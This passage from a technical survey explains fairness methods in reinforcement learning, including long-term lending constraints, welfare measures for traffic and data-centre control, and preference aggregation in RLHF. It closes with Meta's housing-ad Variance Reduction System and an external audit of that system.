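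Whether B has a complaint depends on why the bank changed its standard. If the bank ran out of money, B was unlucky. If it could have foreseen who would apply when, the timing looks more like a way of favouring A. Favouring B within each month would not solve the problem if the number of loans per month stayed the same. Even if the bank approved everyone it could from B, the group would get only 21 loans, and all ten of A's applicants in the second month would have to be refused. The overall approval rates would still be 81% for A and 19% for B. A steady standard works better here than a correction for group membership. If the bank approved 50% of each group in both months, it would make the same 110 loans, and the groups' approval rates would be equal each month and overall.

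In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) also object that adding up monthly gaps gives a bank trained to narrow them a reason to treat members of the same group differently depending on when they apply. They call this temporal discrimination. One more approval, for example, raises B's monthly rate by ten percentage points in the first month but by only one point in the second.

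Their alternative adds up first and divides afterwards:

Long-term benefit rate = expected total supply / expected total demand

For demographic parity, supply is the number of loans a group receives and demand is the number of its applicants. For equal opportunity, both counts include only people who would repay. Xu and colleagues discount both totals over time and measure bias as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. Without discounting, the gap in the table is 65 percentage points, and one more approval for B in either month narrows it by 0.9 points.

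### Training a policy on a ratio

A standard constrained MDP limits a sum of rewards, but the benefit rate is a ratio of two sums. Xu and colleagues get around this with the quotient rule from calculus. If S is a group's total supply and D its total demand, a small change in the policy changes the rate by about

(change in S − S/D × change in D) / D

Each part is an ordinary sum, which existing methods can estimate. Xu and colleagues add the result to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

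Under this formula, a bank could raise a group's approval rate by discouraging applications. Suppose a group has 20 loans from 100 applicants. Approving one more applicant raises its rate by 1 point. Discouraging five of the rejected applicants from applying has about the same effect, although nobody gets an additional loan. Under equal opportunity, the bank could raise the rate by making fewer members of the group creditworthy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest an extra reward for keeping demand up.

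In three simulations, they compared their method with one that maximized reward alone, one that subtracted the past gap from the reward, and one that discouraged actions that widened the gap at the next step.

| Simulation | A group's benefit rate | Gap with Xu and colleagues' method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | loans per person, among people who would repay | 0.02 | 0.16 for reward alone, over 0.08 for the other two |
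| Epidemic | vaccinations per new infection | 0.01 | subtracting the past gap also gave 0.01, with much less reward |
| Monitoring | share of incidents found | lowest of the four | all had less reward |

In the simulated epidemic, the program vaccinates at most one person at a time in a social network, and its reward is the share of people who are not infected. It earned as much reward as the program that ignored fairness. In the monitoring task, the program divides 30 units of attention among five sites. Incidents become rarer at sites that get attention and more common at the rest.

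These results depend partly on the choice of test. Xu and colleagues made the epidemic and monitoring tasks harder because the methods performed similarly on the original versions. In the original monitoring task, even the program that ignored fairness had a gap of only about 0.05. In the harder version, the sites with the most incidents respond most slowly to attention, so a program loses little reward by neglecting them.

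The gaps also closed in different ways. In lending, both groups' benefit rates rose, partly because the disadvantaged group received more loans and partly because slightly fewer of its members would have repaid. In the epidemic, vaccinations moved from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. In monitoring, the gap narrowed largely because incidents increased at the best-served site and decreased at the worst-served one. The benefit rate alone would not show this change in incidents, which residents near the best-served site might not consider an improvement.

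### Learning how people respond

A linear program needs the transition probabilities, which a real lender would have to learn from its own customers. Wen and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same chance of a loan until the lender has enough data, then switching once to the best fair policy. Over N episodes, the total loss from learning grows roughly as N^(2/3).

Satija and colleagues' algorithm updates its policy continually and, with high probability, never uses an unfair one. For each pair of groups, it calculates the worst-case gap by subtracting a low estimate of one group's return from a high estimate of the other's. Suppose a policy's estimated returns are 10 for group A and 9.5 for group B, each give or take 1, and the permitted gap is 2. The true gap could be 11 − 8.5 = 2.5, so the bank cannot use the policy yet. Once the margin of error falls to 0.5, the gap can be at most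 1.5 and the bank can use the policy.

In a lending simulation, this method had almost no violations. A lender that trusted its current estimates lost less reward but often violated the constraint. The guarantee requires a starting policy that already satisfies the fairness constraint by some margin. Satija and colleagues suggest approving everyone, though few banks could afford to do so for long. They argue that without a fair starting policy, no method could rule out unfair decisions in the first episode.

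Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, do not require a known fair policy, and they accept some fairness violations. They treat the whole population as the state and the choice of a classifier as the action. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, penalizes unfairness, raising the penalty when the estimated fairness is below the required level and lowering it when it is above. It also adds a bonus for situations on which it has little data, so that it explores them.

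For K episodes of H steps each, they prove that the total lost reward and the total violation both grow at most on the order of

H² × √(d³ × K)

where d is the number of features that describe the state and action, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but it takes four times as many episodes to halve the bound. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the d features. And it treats learning as a series of separate episodes, whereas a bank cannot start again with a fresh population.

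Yin and colleagues tested L-UCBFair and a more flexible deep-learning method, R-TD3, on simulated populations, some of them fitted to census data. In the simulations, successful behaviour becomes more common within each group. Classifiers optimised only for immediate results pushed the groups towards unequal qualification rates, even with a penalty for violating demographic parity. Both learning methods earned less immediate reward but led both groups to high qualification rates. Because these methods optimise over the long run, they can also target equal qualification rates directly, which no single decision can achieve.

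Newer methods extend these ideas to other settings. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task* (2025) deals with fairness across several tasks at once.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, consider agents that act in a shared environment. Their fair-PPO adds a penalty to PPO:

α × |difference in rewards so far| + β × |difference in expected future rewards|

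Fair-PPO's penalty adds up these differences over pairs of agents with and without a sensitive attribute, and α and β set the weight of the past and the future. In a game where agents collect resources and those with the attribute move more slowly, Fair-PPO gave more equal rewards than ordinary PPO. Rewards fell overall, and agents with and without the attribute lost similar proportions of their rewards.

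### Whether later gains can make up for earlier wrongs

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans every year. The bank approves 90 from A and 10 from B in the first year, then 10 from A and 90 from B in the second. Each group's approval rate over the two years is 50%, so the cumulative gap is zero, although the bank discriminated severely in both years.

If the same people apply in both years, a refusal followed by a loan may be tolerable. In the lending models of Wen et al. and Deng et al., each person deals with the bank repeatedly. In Xu et al.'s lending simulation, each decision concerns a newly drawn applicant, so the loan that balances a refusal goes to someone else. The refused applicant gains nothing, and the members of A refused in the second year lose a loan to correct an injustice they did not commit.

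The case for compensation across time is stronger when the harm affected the group as a whole. If refusals left a neighbourhood with fewer businesses, lending more there later repairs some of the damage, even if the loans go to different people. A stepwise rule would forbid this, because it requires equal rates from now on, whatever happened before. Later gains can therefore compensate a group without compensating the person whom the bank wrongly refused.

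The mathematics of these methods often determines how far later gains can make up for earlier unfairness, without anyone discussing the choice. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a loan a year from now counts only 28% as much as one today, so it takes about 3.5 of those later loans to balance one refusal now. R-TD3 instead gives more weight to fairness later on. That weight rises steadily from almost zero to one over each episode, so the method barely penalizes early unfairness. Yin and colleagues' bound on violations lets an episode that is fairer than required offset one that is less fair. Fair-PPO does not let opposite differences cancel out. If an agent is 4 points behind now and expects to gain 4 more than its rival later, the two would end up equal, but the penalty counts both differences.

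One compromise is to limit the gap at every step as well as in total. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for fairness to each cohort throughout training and use, along with a long-term goal of equal features across groups. If the bank above may favour B by at most 20 percentage points in any year, it can make up at most 20 of the 80 missing loans a year. Making up all 80 then takes four years instead of one, but no single cohort of A's applicants bears the whole disadvantage.

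### Simulated people, fixed groups and average guarantees

All the experiments in this section used simulated populations, so they show what a policy achieves if the designers' assumptions about people are right. Yin and colleagues say that only deployment on real populations could truly validate such methods, and that such deployment may raise ethical problems. They add that the people affected may not accept temporary unfairness or lower returns, particularly when the promised benefits depend on assumptions that may be false.

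The methods also require data on everyone's group membership. Satija and colleagues assume that this membership is observable and stays the same throughout an episode. *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) likewise takes the groups as given. These models would not fit someone who becomes disabled after a first loan. A policy that equalizes results by sex and by race separately may also produce worse results for people of a particular sex and race.

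Checking fairness at every step may be impossible if the groups do not all appear at once. Cimpean and colleagues give the example of a credit card company that checks transactions hourly, while customers on different continents shop at different times. The company has to compare decisions over a longer period. If it considers only a window of recent decisions, as Cimpean and colleagues' hiring program does, unfair decisions no longer count once they fall outside that window.

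Finally, most of the constraints apply to expected values. The firm that had to divide its jobs equally between two colleges does so on average over many possible histories. In any one history, it has about a 10% chance of hiring nobody from the new college for two years. The policy satisfies the constraint even then, so the constraint doesn't protect the new college's graduates who apply during those years.

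## Sharing reward among individuals: traffic lights and language models

The long-run constraints in the previous section compare groups, and the decision maker still aims to maximize its own reward. An approach from welfare economics instead calculates a separate return for each affected person and evaluates all the returns together. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena et al., 2022) distinguishes "societal" fairness, which protects people from discrimination by race or sex, from "non-societal" fairness, which often concerns dividing a resource such as bandwidth. The welfare approach fits non-societal fairness most easily.

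### Comparing sets of returns

Suppose one policy gives person A a return of 10 and person B a return of 2, while another gives them 6 and 5. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) sets three requirements for choosing between such policies. Impartiality means that swapping the names changes nothing, so (10, 2) is as good as (2, 10). Efficiency means that a policy is better if it helps someone and harms nobody, so (5, 5) is better than (0, 0). Equity means that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it is smaller than the gap between them, so moving 1 from A to B improves (10, 2) to (9, 3).

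These properties don't settle the choice between (10, 2) and (6, 5), because the total also falls, from 12 to 11. Siddique and colleagues use the generalized Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum:

G = w₁ × lowest return + w₂ × second lowest + ... + wₙ × highest

The weights add to 1 and decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off, as in the ordered average that Dinh and colleagues used for rankings. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, (6, 5) scores 5.25 and (10, 2) scores 4. The (6, 5) policy scores higher whenever the worse-off person's weight is above about 0.57. If nearly all the weight goes to the lowest return, the rule becomes maximin, which maximizes the return of the worst-off person.

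Network engineers often use α-fairness instead, as Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in their survey, also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. It adds up a transformed version of each return v:

v^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log v if α = 1

A higher α gives more priority to people with low returns. The measure is the sum of the returns when α = 0, ranks policies by the product of the returns when α = 1, and approaches maximin as α goes to infinity. A higher score is better in each row of the table.

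| Measure | (10, 2) | (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 12 | 11 |
| Gini, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Product (same order as α = 1) | 20 | 30 |
| α = 2 | −0.60 | −0.37 |
| Maximin | 2 | 5 |

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2022) look for axioms that would settle which measure to use. The first three are efficiency, impartiality and continuity. Continuity means that if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two must match its score. The last axiom is that only the ratios between old and new returns matter, so if a change of policy doubles A's return and halves B's, whether that counts as an improvement must not depend on the original returns. They prove that when every state offers at least four actions, the only measures that satisfy all four axioms are the product of returns (Nash welfare) and measures that rank policies in the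 same order as that product.

The ratio axiom ensures that a change of units does not change which policy is chosen. If we measure A's return in units a tenth as large, the two policies become (100, 2) and (60, 5). Their Gini scores are then 26.5 and 18.75, which reverses the choice. Their products are 200 and 300, so the product still favors the second policy. Maximin also violates the ratio axiom, and it violates efficiency because it scores (2, 3) and (2, 10) equally.

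Nash welfare multiplies people's rewards, so it still requires a meaningful zero. Engineers usually enter waiting times as negative rewards, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so making both people wait longer would raise the product. Nash welfare also protects the worst off less than maximin does. Mandal and Gan prove only that each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy.

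Mandal and Gan also find that the regret from learning a policy can grow exponentially with the number of people under the Nash objective, but not under maximin or the Gini function. This growth is less serious than it sounds, because if each person can collect at most H, the Nash product can reach Hⁿ, and dividing the upper bound on regret by Hⁿ removes the exponential growth.

### When fairness needs a coin or a memory

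Suppose the only options are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Always choosing the same one gives a Gini score of 2.5. A coin toss gives each person an expected return of 5, for a score of 5. Siddique and colleagues prove that if fairness concerns expected returns, a policy that uses only the current state can always do as well as any other, but it may have to randomize. The coin toss is fair on average, but somebody always ends up with nothing, so if we score each outcome and then average the scores, it also gets only 2.5.

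If the choice comes up repeatedly, A and B can take turns, like the Airbnb hosts earlier, but the policy then has to remember whose turn it is. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of fairness non-Markovian because it depends on the history, not only the current state.

Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a programme that delivers 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. Another sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first plan B has none after two months, and early doses may save the most lives. They therefore distinguish fairness at the end of the process from fairness at regular intervals, after every decision, or after particular events, such as each millionth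 dose.

A program can often restore the Markov property by adding a memory to the state. One bit is enough for two people who take turns. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory works exactly when a machine with finitely many states could keep track of how well each person has done, which rules out running totals that can grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes letting older benefits count for less. If a person can gain at most 1 per round and past benefits lose a tenth of their value each round, nobody's total can exceed 10. The disadvantage is that someone passed over 50 rounds ago has almost no claim left.

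Memory also makes learning harder. In one simulation, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers who are not always present. A program that remembers how many doughnuts each customer has received must handle nearly 97 million possible combinations of counts. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each experience by also calculating what would have followed if the counts had been different. It can do this because the counts don't affect which customers are present. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation where the goal was to keep the number of loans to two groups equal.

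A fair plan can be hard to stick to even with a memory. Suppose A receives 10 and B nothing in the first month, and in the second they can receive either (4, 4) or (0, 10). Over both months, (0, 10) is better because it brings the totals to (10, 10) instead of (14, 4). Someone who judges only the second month would choose (4, 4), because its Gini score is 4 and that of (0, 10) is 2.5. Siddique and colleagues point out that standard planning methods, which work backwards from the last step, can therefore fail when rewards are discounted. The problem disappears for long-run average rewards if the system can get from any lasting state to any other.

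### Traffic lights and a data centre

Siddique and colleagues simulated a junction of four roads with two lanes each. At each step, the controller chose one of four light settings, using the waiting times and density of stopped cars in every lane. Each road's reward was minus the total waiting time of its cars. They trained three standard algorithms to minimize total waiting time, and trained adapted versions to maximize the Gini function. This function weighted the roads from worst-off to best-off, halving the weight each time, so the worst-off road received 53% of the total weight and the best-off received 7%.

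All three adapted algorithms produced better Gini scores and more even waiting times than the originals. The researchers trained them to do this, so the effect on the average wait is more informative. In an earlier version of the experiment, Weng (2019) found that the fair controller raised the average wait by 1.5%, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps. A fixed cycle of lights had the worst Gini score, although Siddique and colleagues tuned its timing over many simulations. Giving each road a regular turn is evidently not enough when traffic is uneven.

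The controller compares roads rather than individual drivers. If 30 cars on one road wait 10 seconds each, their total wait is 300 seconds. If two cars on another road wait 100 seconds each, their total is 200 seconds. The controller would treat the busy road as worse off, although its drivers each wait a tenth as long.

The data-centre experiment divided bandwidth among 16 computers. Each computer's reward was its bandwidth, reduced according to the longest queue in the network, so congestion anywhere lowered every computer's reward. The adapted algorithms again had better Gini scores and distributed bandwidth more evenly. However, because the weights halve from each computer to the next better-off one, the eight best-off computers account for only 0.4% of the Gini score, which makes it much closer to maximin than one would expect from the word "average".

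### One reward model for people who disagree

Language models raise the same problem when developers train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses with high predicted rewards. The reward model usually assumes that

P(response y preferred to z) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

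where r is the reward. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a long answer to a short one in nine comparisons out of ten, and the other 20% prefer the short one equally often. A single reward model fitted to all the data learns that people choose the long answer 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05.

The reward model averages the raters' preferences, and training then leads the language model to write the long answer, which the majority prefers, almost every time rather than 74% of the time. Training maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. If both answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the long answer e^(1.05/0.1), or about 35,000, times as often as the short one.

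*The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives the aim of maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities from widely accepted axioms. One defence of RLHF is that it achieves this aim, but fitting one reward model to pooled choices doesn't always do so. Suppose three people each get 1 more unit of reward from y than from z, and a fourth gets 5 more from z. The sum is higher for z. By the formula above, the three choose y 73% of the time and the fourth almost never does, for an average of 55%, so the reward model scores y higher. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that giving slightly more weight to one source of training data can raise or lower total welfare. RLHF ensures only that these effects cancel out on average, whereas maximizing total welfare would require each effect to be zero.

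### Training for the worst-off raters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to this problem. The method assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model in steps, each time raising the reward of the group of raters whose reward is currently lowest.

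They first show how a single reward model fails. When two groups of raters, simulated by GPT-4, were equally large, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance. The next table shows, for three pairs of groups, how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. The majority's figure comes first.

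| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The MaxMin reward models came from evenly divided raters, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gains in that row are mostly two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance because there were only 50 test questions.

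Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. The model that RLHF produces serves a group less well than a model tailored to that group, and the gap grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more unusual. But no single model can satisfy everyone when preferences truly conflict. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses simulated raters who want answers of 20–35, 40–60 or 60–90 words, and no length suits all three groups. MaxMin produces a compromise between such groups but doesn't remove the conflict.

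The designer also has to choose a common zero and scale for the groups' rewards, because comparisons alone don't determine which group is worst off. The choice formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

MaxMin needs a good reward model for each group, which is hard to train when the group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin served it roughly as well as the majority. Their method learns features of good answers from all raters, and the only thing it estimates separately for each group is how much that group values those features. The table shows the minority's average score under MaxMin and then under the shared method, on two tasks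 with simulated preferences.

| Minority's share of data | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny. In mathematics it does worse than MaxMin once the minority reaches 15%, perhaps because each group's own data is then sufficient and the shared features blur a real difference between the groups. Both methods score well below MaxMin given the true rewards, which scores 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

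In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as the groups. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict answers to international opinion surveys. To combine the countries' rewards, they used the minimum, the average, the maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. They recommend the adaptive rule, but their figures show little difference between the rules when the model predicted what share of people chose each answer. When it ranked the answers, the adaptive rule had the best average score in one test (0.61, against 0.53 to 0.58), but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging (0.47 against 0.45). They acknowledge that countries' answers to these surveys may be unusually easy to reconcile.

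Efficiency also matters because their fairness index measures only how equal the countries' scores are. In one test the index reached its maximum of 1.00, although the model put the answers in exactly the right order only 28% of the time.

These experiments used artificial or predicted preferences. For evidence from people, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about language models are subjective and depend on context. It also cites Ali and colleagues' *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which found that a model's behaviour can change with the raters' demographics, the rating scale and how disagreement is handled. Raters may also disagree because some of them make mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that training on majority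 labels for hate speech made models overconfident on posts that divided the raters, but with three raters per post, its data could not distinguish a minority view from a misreading.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three alternatives to a compromise answer: presenting the range of views people hold, adapting to a stated perspective, and giving each answer as often as people in a population would. Each needs its own test. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall support of 50%.

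### What a set of returns leaves out

Impartial welfare measures depend only on the returns, not on who receives them or why. Reuel and Ma note that impartiality treats all users as identical. If A earns 10 and B earns 2 because A works five times as many hours, a transfer from A to B still counts as an improvement. The merit-based rules for hiring have the opposite fault because they let a firm always choose the better candidate and leave the other with nothing. A designer can allow for merit by subtracting an amount for A's effort from her return, but people may then dispute the amount.

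Impartial measures also leave out group history, for the same reason. Suppose four people, two from group A and two from group B, receive returns of 10, 10, 2 and 2. If each group has one person with 10 and one with 2, both groups average 6. If both low returns go to group B, the averages are 10 and 2. Every impartial measure gives these two outcomes the same score. A city could therefore leave the same neighbourhood worst off year after year without lowering its score, as long as the set of returns stayed the same. Using group averages as the returns would reveal the gap between groups but hide differences within them. It would still not distinguish a group that has just fallen behind from one that has been behind for decades.

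With language models, ignoring merit means treating every preference as equally legitimate. If a small group of raters wants abusive answers, maximin may identify them as the worst off and train the model to please them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of commitments that no preference may override, and accepts that this would exclude many preferences people have. It opposes letting everyone affected negotiate the standards, because people whose values violate the floor could then get those values approved.

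## Housing advertisements at Meta: reinforcement learning inside a ranking system

Nearly all the long-run methods so far were tested on simulated people. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used a learned policy to change who sees real housing advertisements, under a legal settlement with published targets.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the case began with a complaint to the US housing department in August 2018. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, and a court approved the settlement six days later. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists the terms. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It stopped using a tool that found housing audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed not to let housing advertisers target people by protected characteristics. It also had to build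 what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

VRS addresses a problem that can arise even when an advertiser targets a balanced audience. Meta's algorithms pick which members of that audience see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The government alleged that these predictions used information related to sex and race, and skewed who saw housing advertisements.

### Who could see the advertisement and who did

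Each time someone scrolls to an advertising slot, Meta ranks the candidate advertisements for that person. The people to protect are those who see the ranking, rather than those being ranked, as in the earlier examples. The fairness criterion measures how one advertisement's impressions (the times it was shown) divide between groups across many such rankings.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap as

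Variance = ½ × Σ |delivery ratio(g) − eligible ratio(g)|, summed over all groups g

Variance here means the gap between the delivery ratio and the eligible ratio, not statistical variance. The delivery ratio is a group's share of the advertisement's impressions. The eligible ratio is its share of all advertising impressions the targeted audience received in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more. Suppose an audience has 100 men and 100 women, and that month each woman saw 60 advertisements and each man saw 40. The eligible ratio is then 60% women. If an advertisement for a flat gets 1,000 impressions, 700 of them among women, the variance is 10%, and moving 100 of those impressions from women to men would remove it.

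Timmaraju and colleagues say the goal corresponds to equal opportunity if we treat the advertiser's targeting as a test of who is qualified, and to demographic parity if we don't. Demographic parity seems the better description, because living within 15 miles of a flat doesn't show that someone wants it or can afford it. The criterion is therefore parity of exposure within a chosen pool, much like LinkedIn's, but measured over the advertisement's whole run.

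### The controller in the auction

An auction determines which advertisement fills the slot. VRS changes one part of the total bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

If a housing advertisement has an advertiser's bid of 10 and a quality bid of 2, and the best rival totals 15, it needs a multiplier of 1.3 on the advertiser's bid to tie. Meta applies the same multiplier to every advertisement it wants to raise, set at a level that would have been enough to tie in about 40% of past auctions.

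A learned controller chooses when to apply it. Timmaraju and colleagues describe the problem as an MDP:

- **State:** a numerical summary of the user's activity, plus the direction of the advertisement's current gap for each group. The size of the gap is left out.
- **Action:** raise the bid or leave it alone. In a second version, the controller lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.
- **Reward:** nothing until the advertisement has had k more impressions, then the number that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones.

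If women are underserved and seven of the next ten impressions go to women, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4. Meta waits for a batch so that it doesn't attach a sex or race to any one impression. But the controller has to decide about one user at a time, so it must work out from batch totals what each user contributed. A neural network gives each of the ten users a value, and training adjusts the network until the ten values add up to the batch's reward. After many batches, the network can estimate whether showing the advertisement to a particular user would narrow the gap.

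The training data come from a simulator that replays logged auctions with random adjustments. The policy stays fixed once deployed, although Meta keeps updating each advertisement's measured gap.

The privacy measures keep users' sex and race out of the controller, but its network still needs to infer them. When women are underserved, the correct value is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, so a network that predicts this value well has in effect learned to tell women from men.

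This is also a limited kind of reinforcement learning. Timmaraju and colleagues note that an adjustment doesn't influence which user comes next, and that the measured gap stays constant within a batch. The best policy is therefore to take the most valuable action each time, as in a bandit problem, and standard methods that plan ahead would be unnecessarily complex. FairCo also corrects past deficits without planning, but its correction grows with the deficit, whereas VRS makes the same adjustment for a gap of 1% as for one of 30%.

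Sex and race have separate controllers, each with one vote on whether to increase a user's chance of seeing the advertisement. A tie means no increase. If women and Black users are both underserved, a Black man gets one vote for an increase and one against, so his chance does not go up.

In a two-week live test, a version that could only raise bids cut the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. A version that could both raise and lower bids cut it by 76% and 54%. The second version had achieved cuts of 92% and 68% in simulation, so the simulated results in earlier sections might also shrink in live use.

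### Estimating race without recording it

Users report their own sex, but Meta has no record of their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines census data on surnames and postal areas to calculate the probability that someone belongs to each racial group. If one probability exceeds 50%, Meta counts the person in that group. It then adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can trace them back to an individual.

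Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, used invented data to test how the noise affects the measured gap (*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, 2023). Without noise, the average variance was 5.0%, and 96% of advertisements were within the 10% limit. With noise, the average was 6.7%, and 85% were within the limit. One advertisement's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same impressions. The noise therefore tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are, and it makes the figure for a single advertisement unreliable.

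### Targets, results and an expired term

The settlement's targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a limit, rose in stages. The table gives these targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions, alongside Guidehouse's figures for the first and fifth reporting periods. The figures for the fifth are from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

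| Limit on variance | January–April 2023, target / result | May–August 2024, target / result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% / 87.6% | 90.2% / 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% / 78.1% | 78.3% / 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% / 75.6% | 80.1% / 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% / 52.1% | 56.8% / 64.0% |

In the final stage, the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were about one to six points higher, and Meta met those too.

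Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the match offers limited reassurance because the firm applied the formula to totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement. Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on invented data, but it ran no advertisements of its own. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026, so it has ended unless the parties extended the agreement. The department's case page lists five reviewer reports, the last covering the summer of 2024, which leaves nearly 22 months of the term without a listed report. A separate page, the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), was last updated on January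 24, 2025, as of a year later.

### An audit with $20 advertisements

Outside researchers can test the system by buying advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for a day each, with a budget of $20 apiece. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. None of the advertisements concerned housing, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label, as one in each pair would. The topics included golf, a hair product, university courses and insurance. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex.

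VRS met the settlement's requirement. In all 18 tests for race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Variance for sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 tests, so there was little to correct. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible ratio, and they used the average delivery of the VRS advertisements, which were therefore bound to look close to it. Their estimate was 42% Black, and a separate check supports it, since 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts were Black.

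But the labelled advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people was 12.0% higher. With a fixed budget, these are nearly the same finding. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Philosophers call this levelling down: achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

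The controller's reward is a likely explanation. It depends on how each batch of k impressions is divided between groups, but not on how long the batch takes, what it costs or how many different people it includes. The reward therefore doesn't penalize a policy for making impressions scarcer. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that VRS not reduce the total number of impressions.

These were small advertisements in one state, and each pair ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. The comparison also assumes that the housing label changes nothing else about delivery. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

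The audit also tested whether the cost was avoidable. The researchers split $20 into four $5 campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single $20 VRS campaign. Advertisers could not do this for real housing, because the settlement forbids Meta from offering them such targeting. But Meta could split the budgets itself, using the estimates it already makes.

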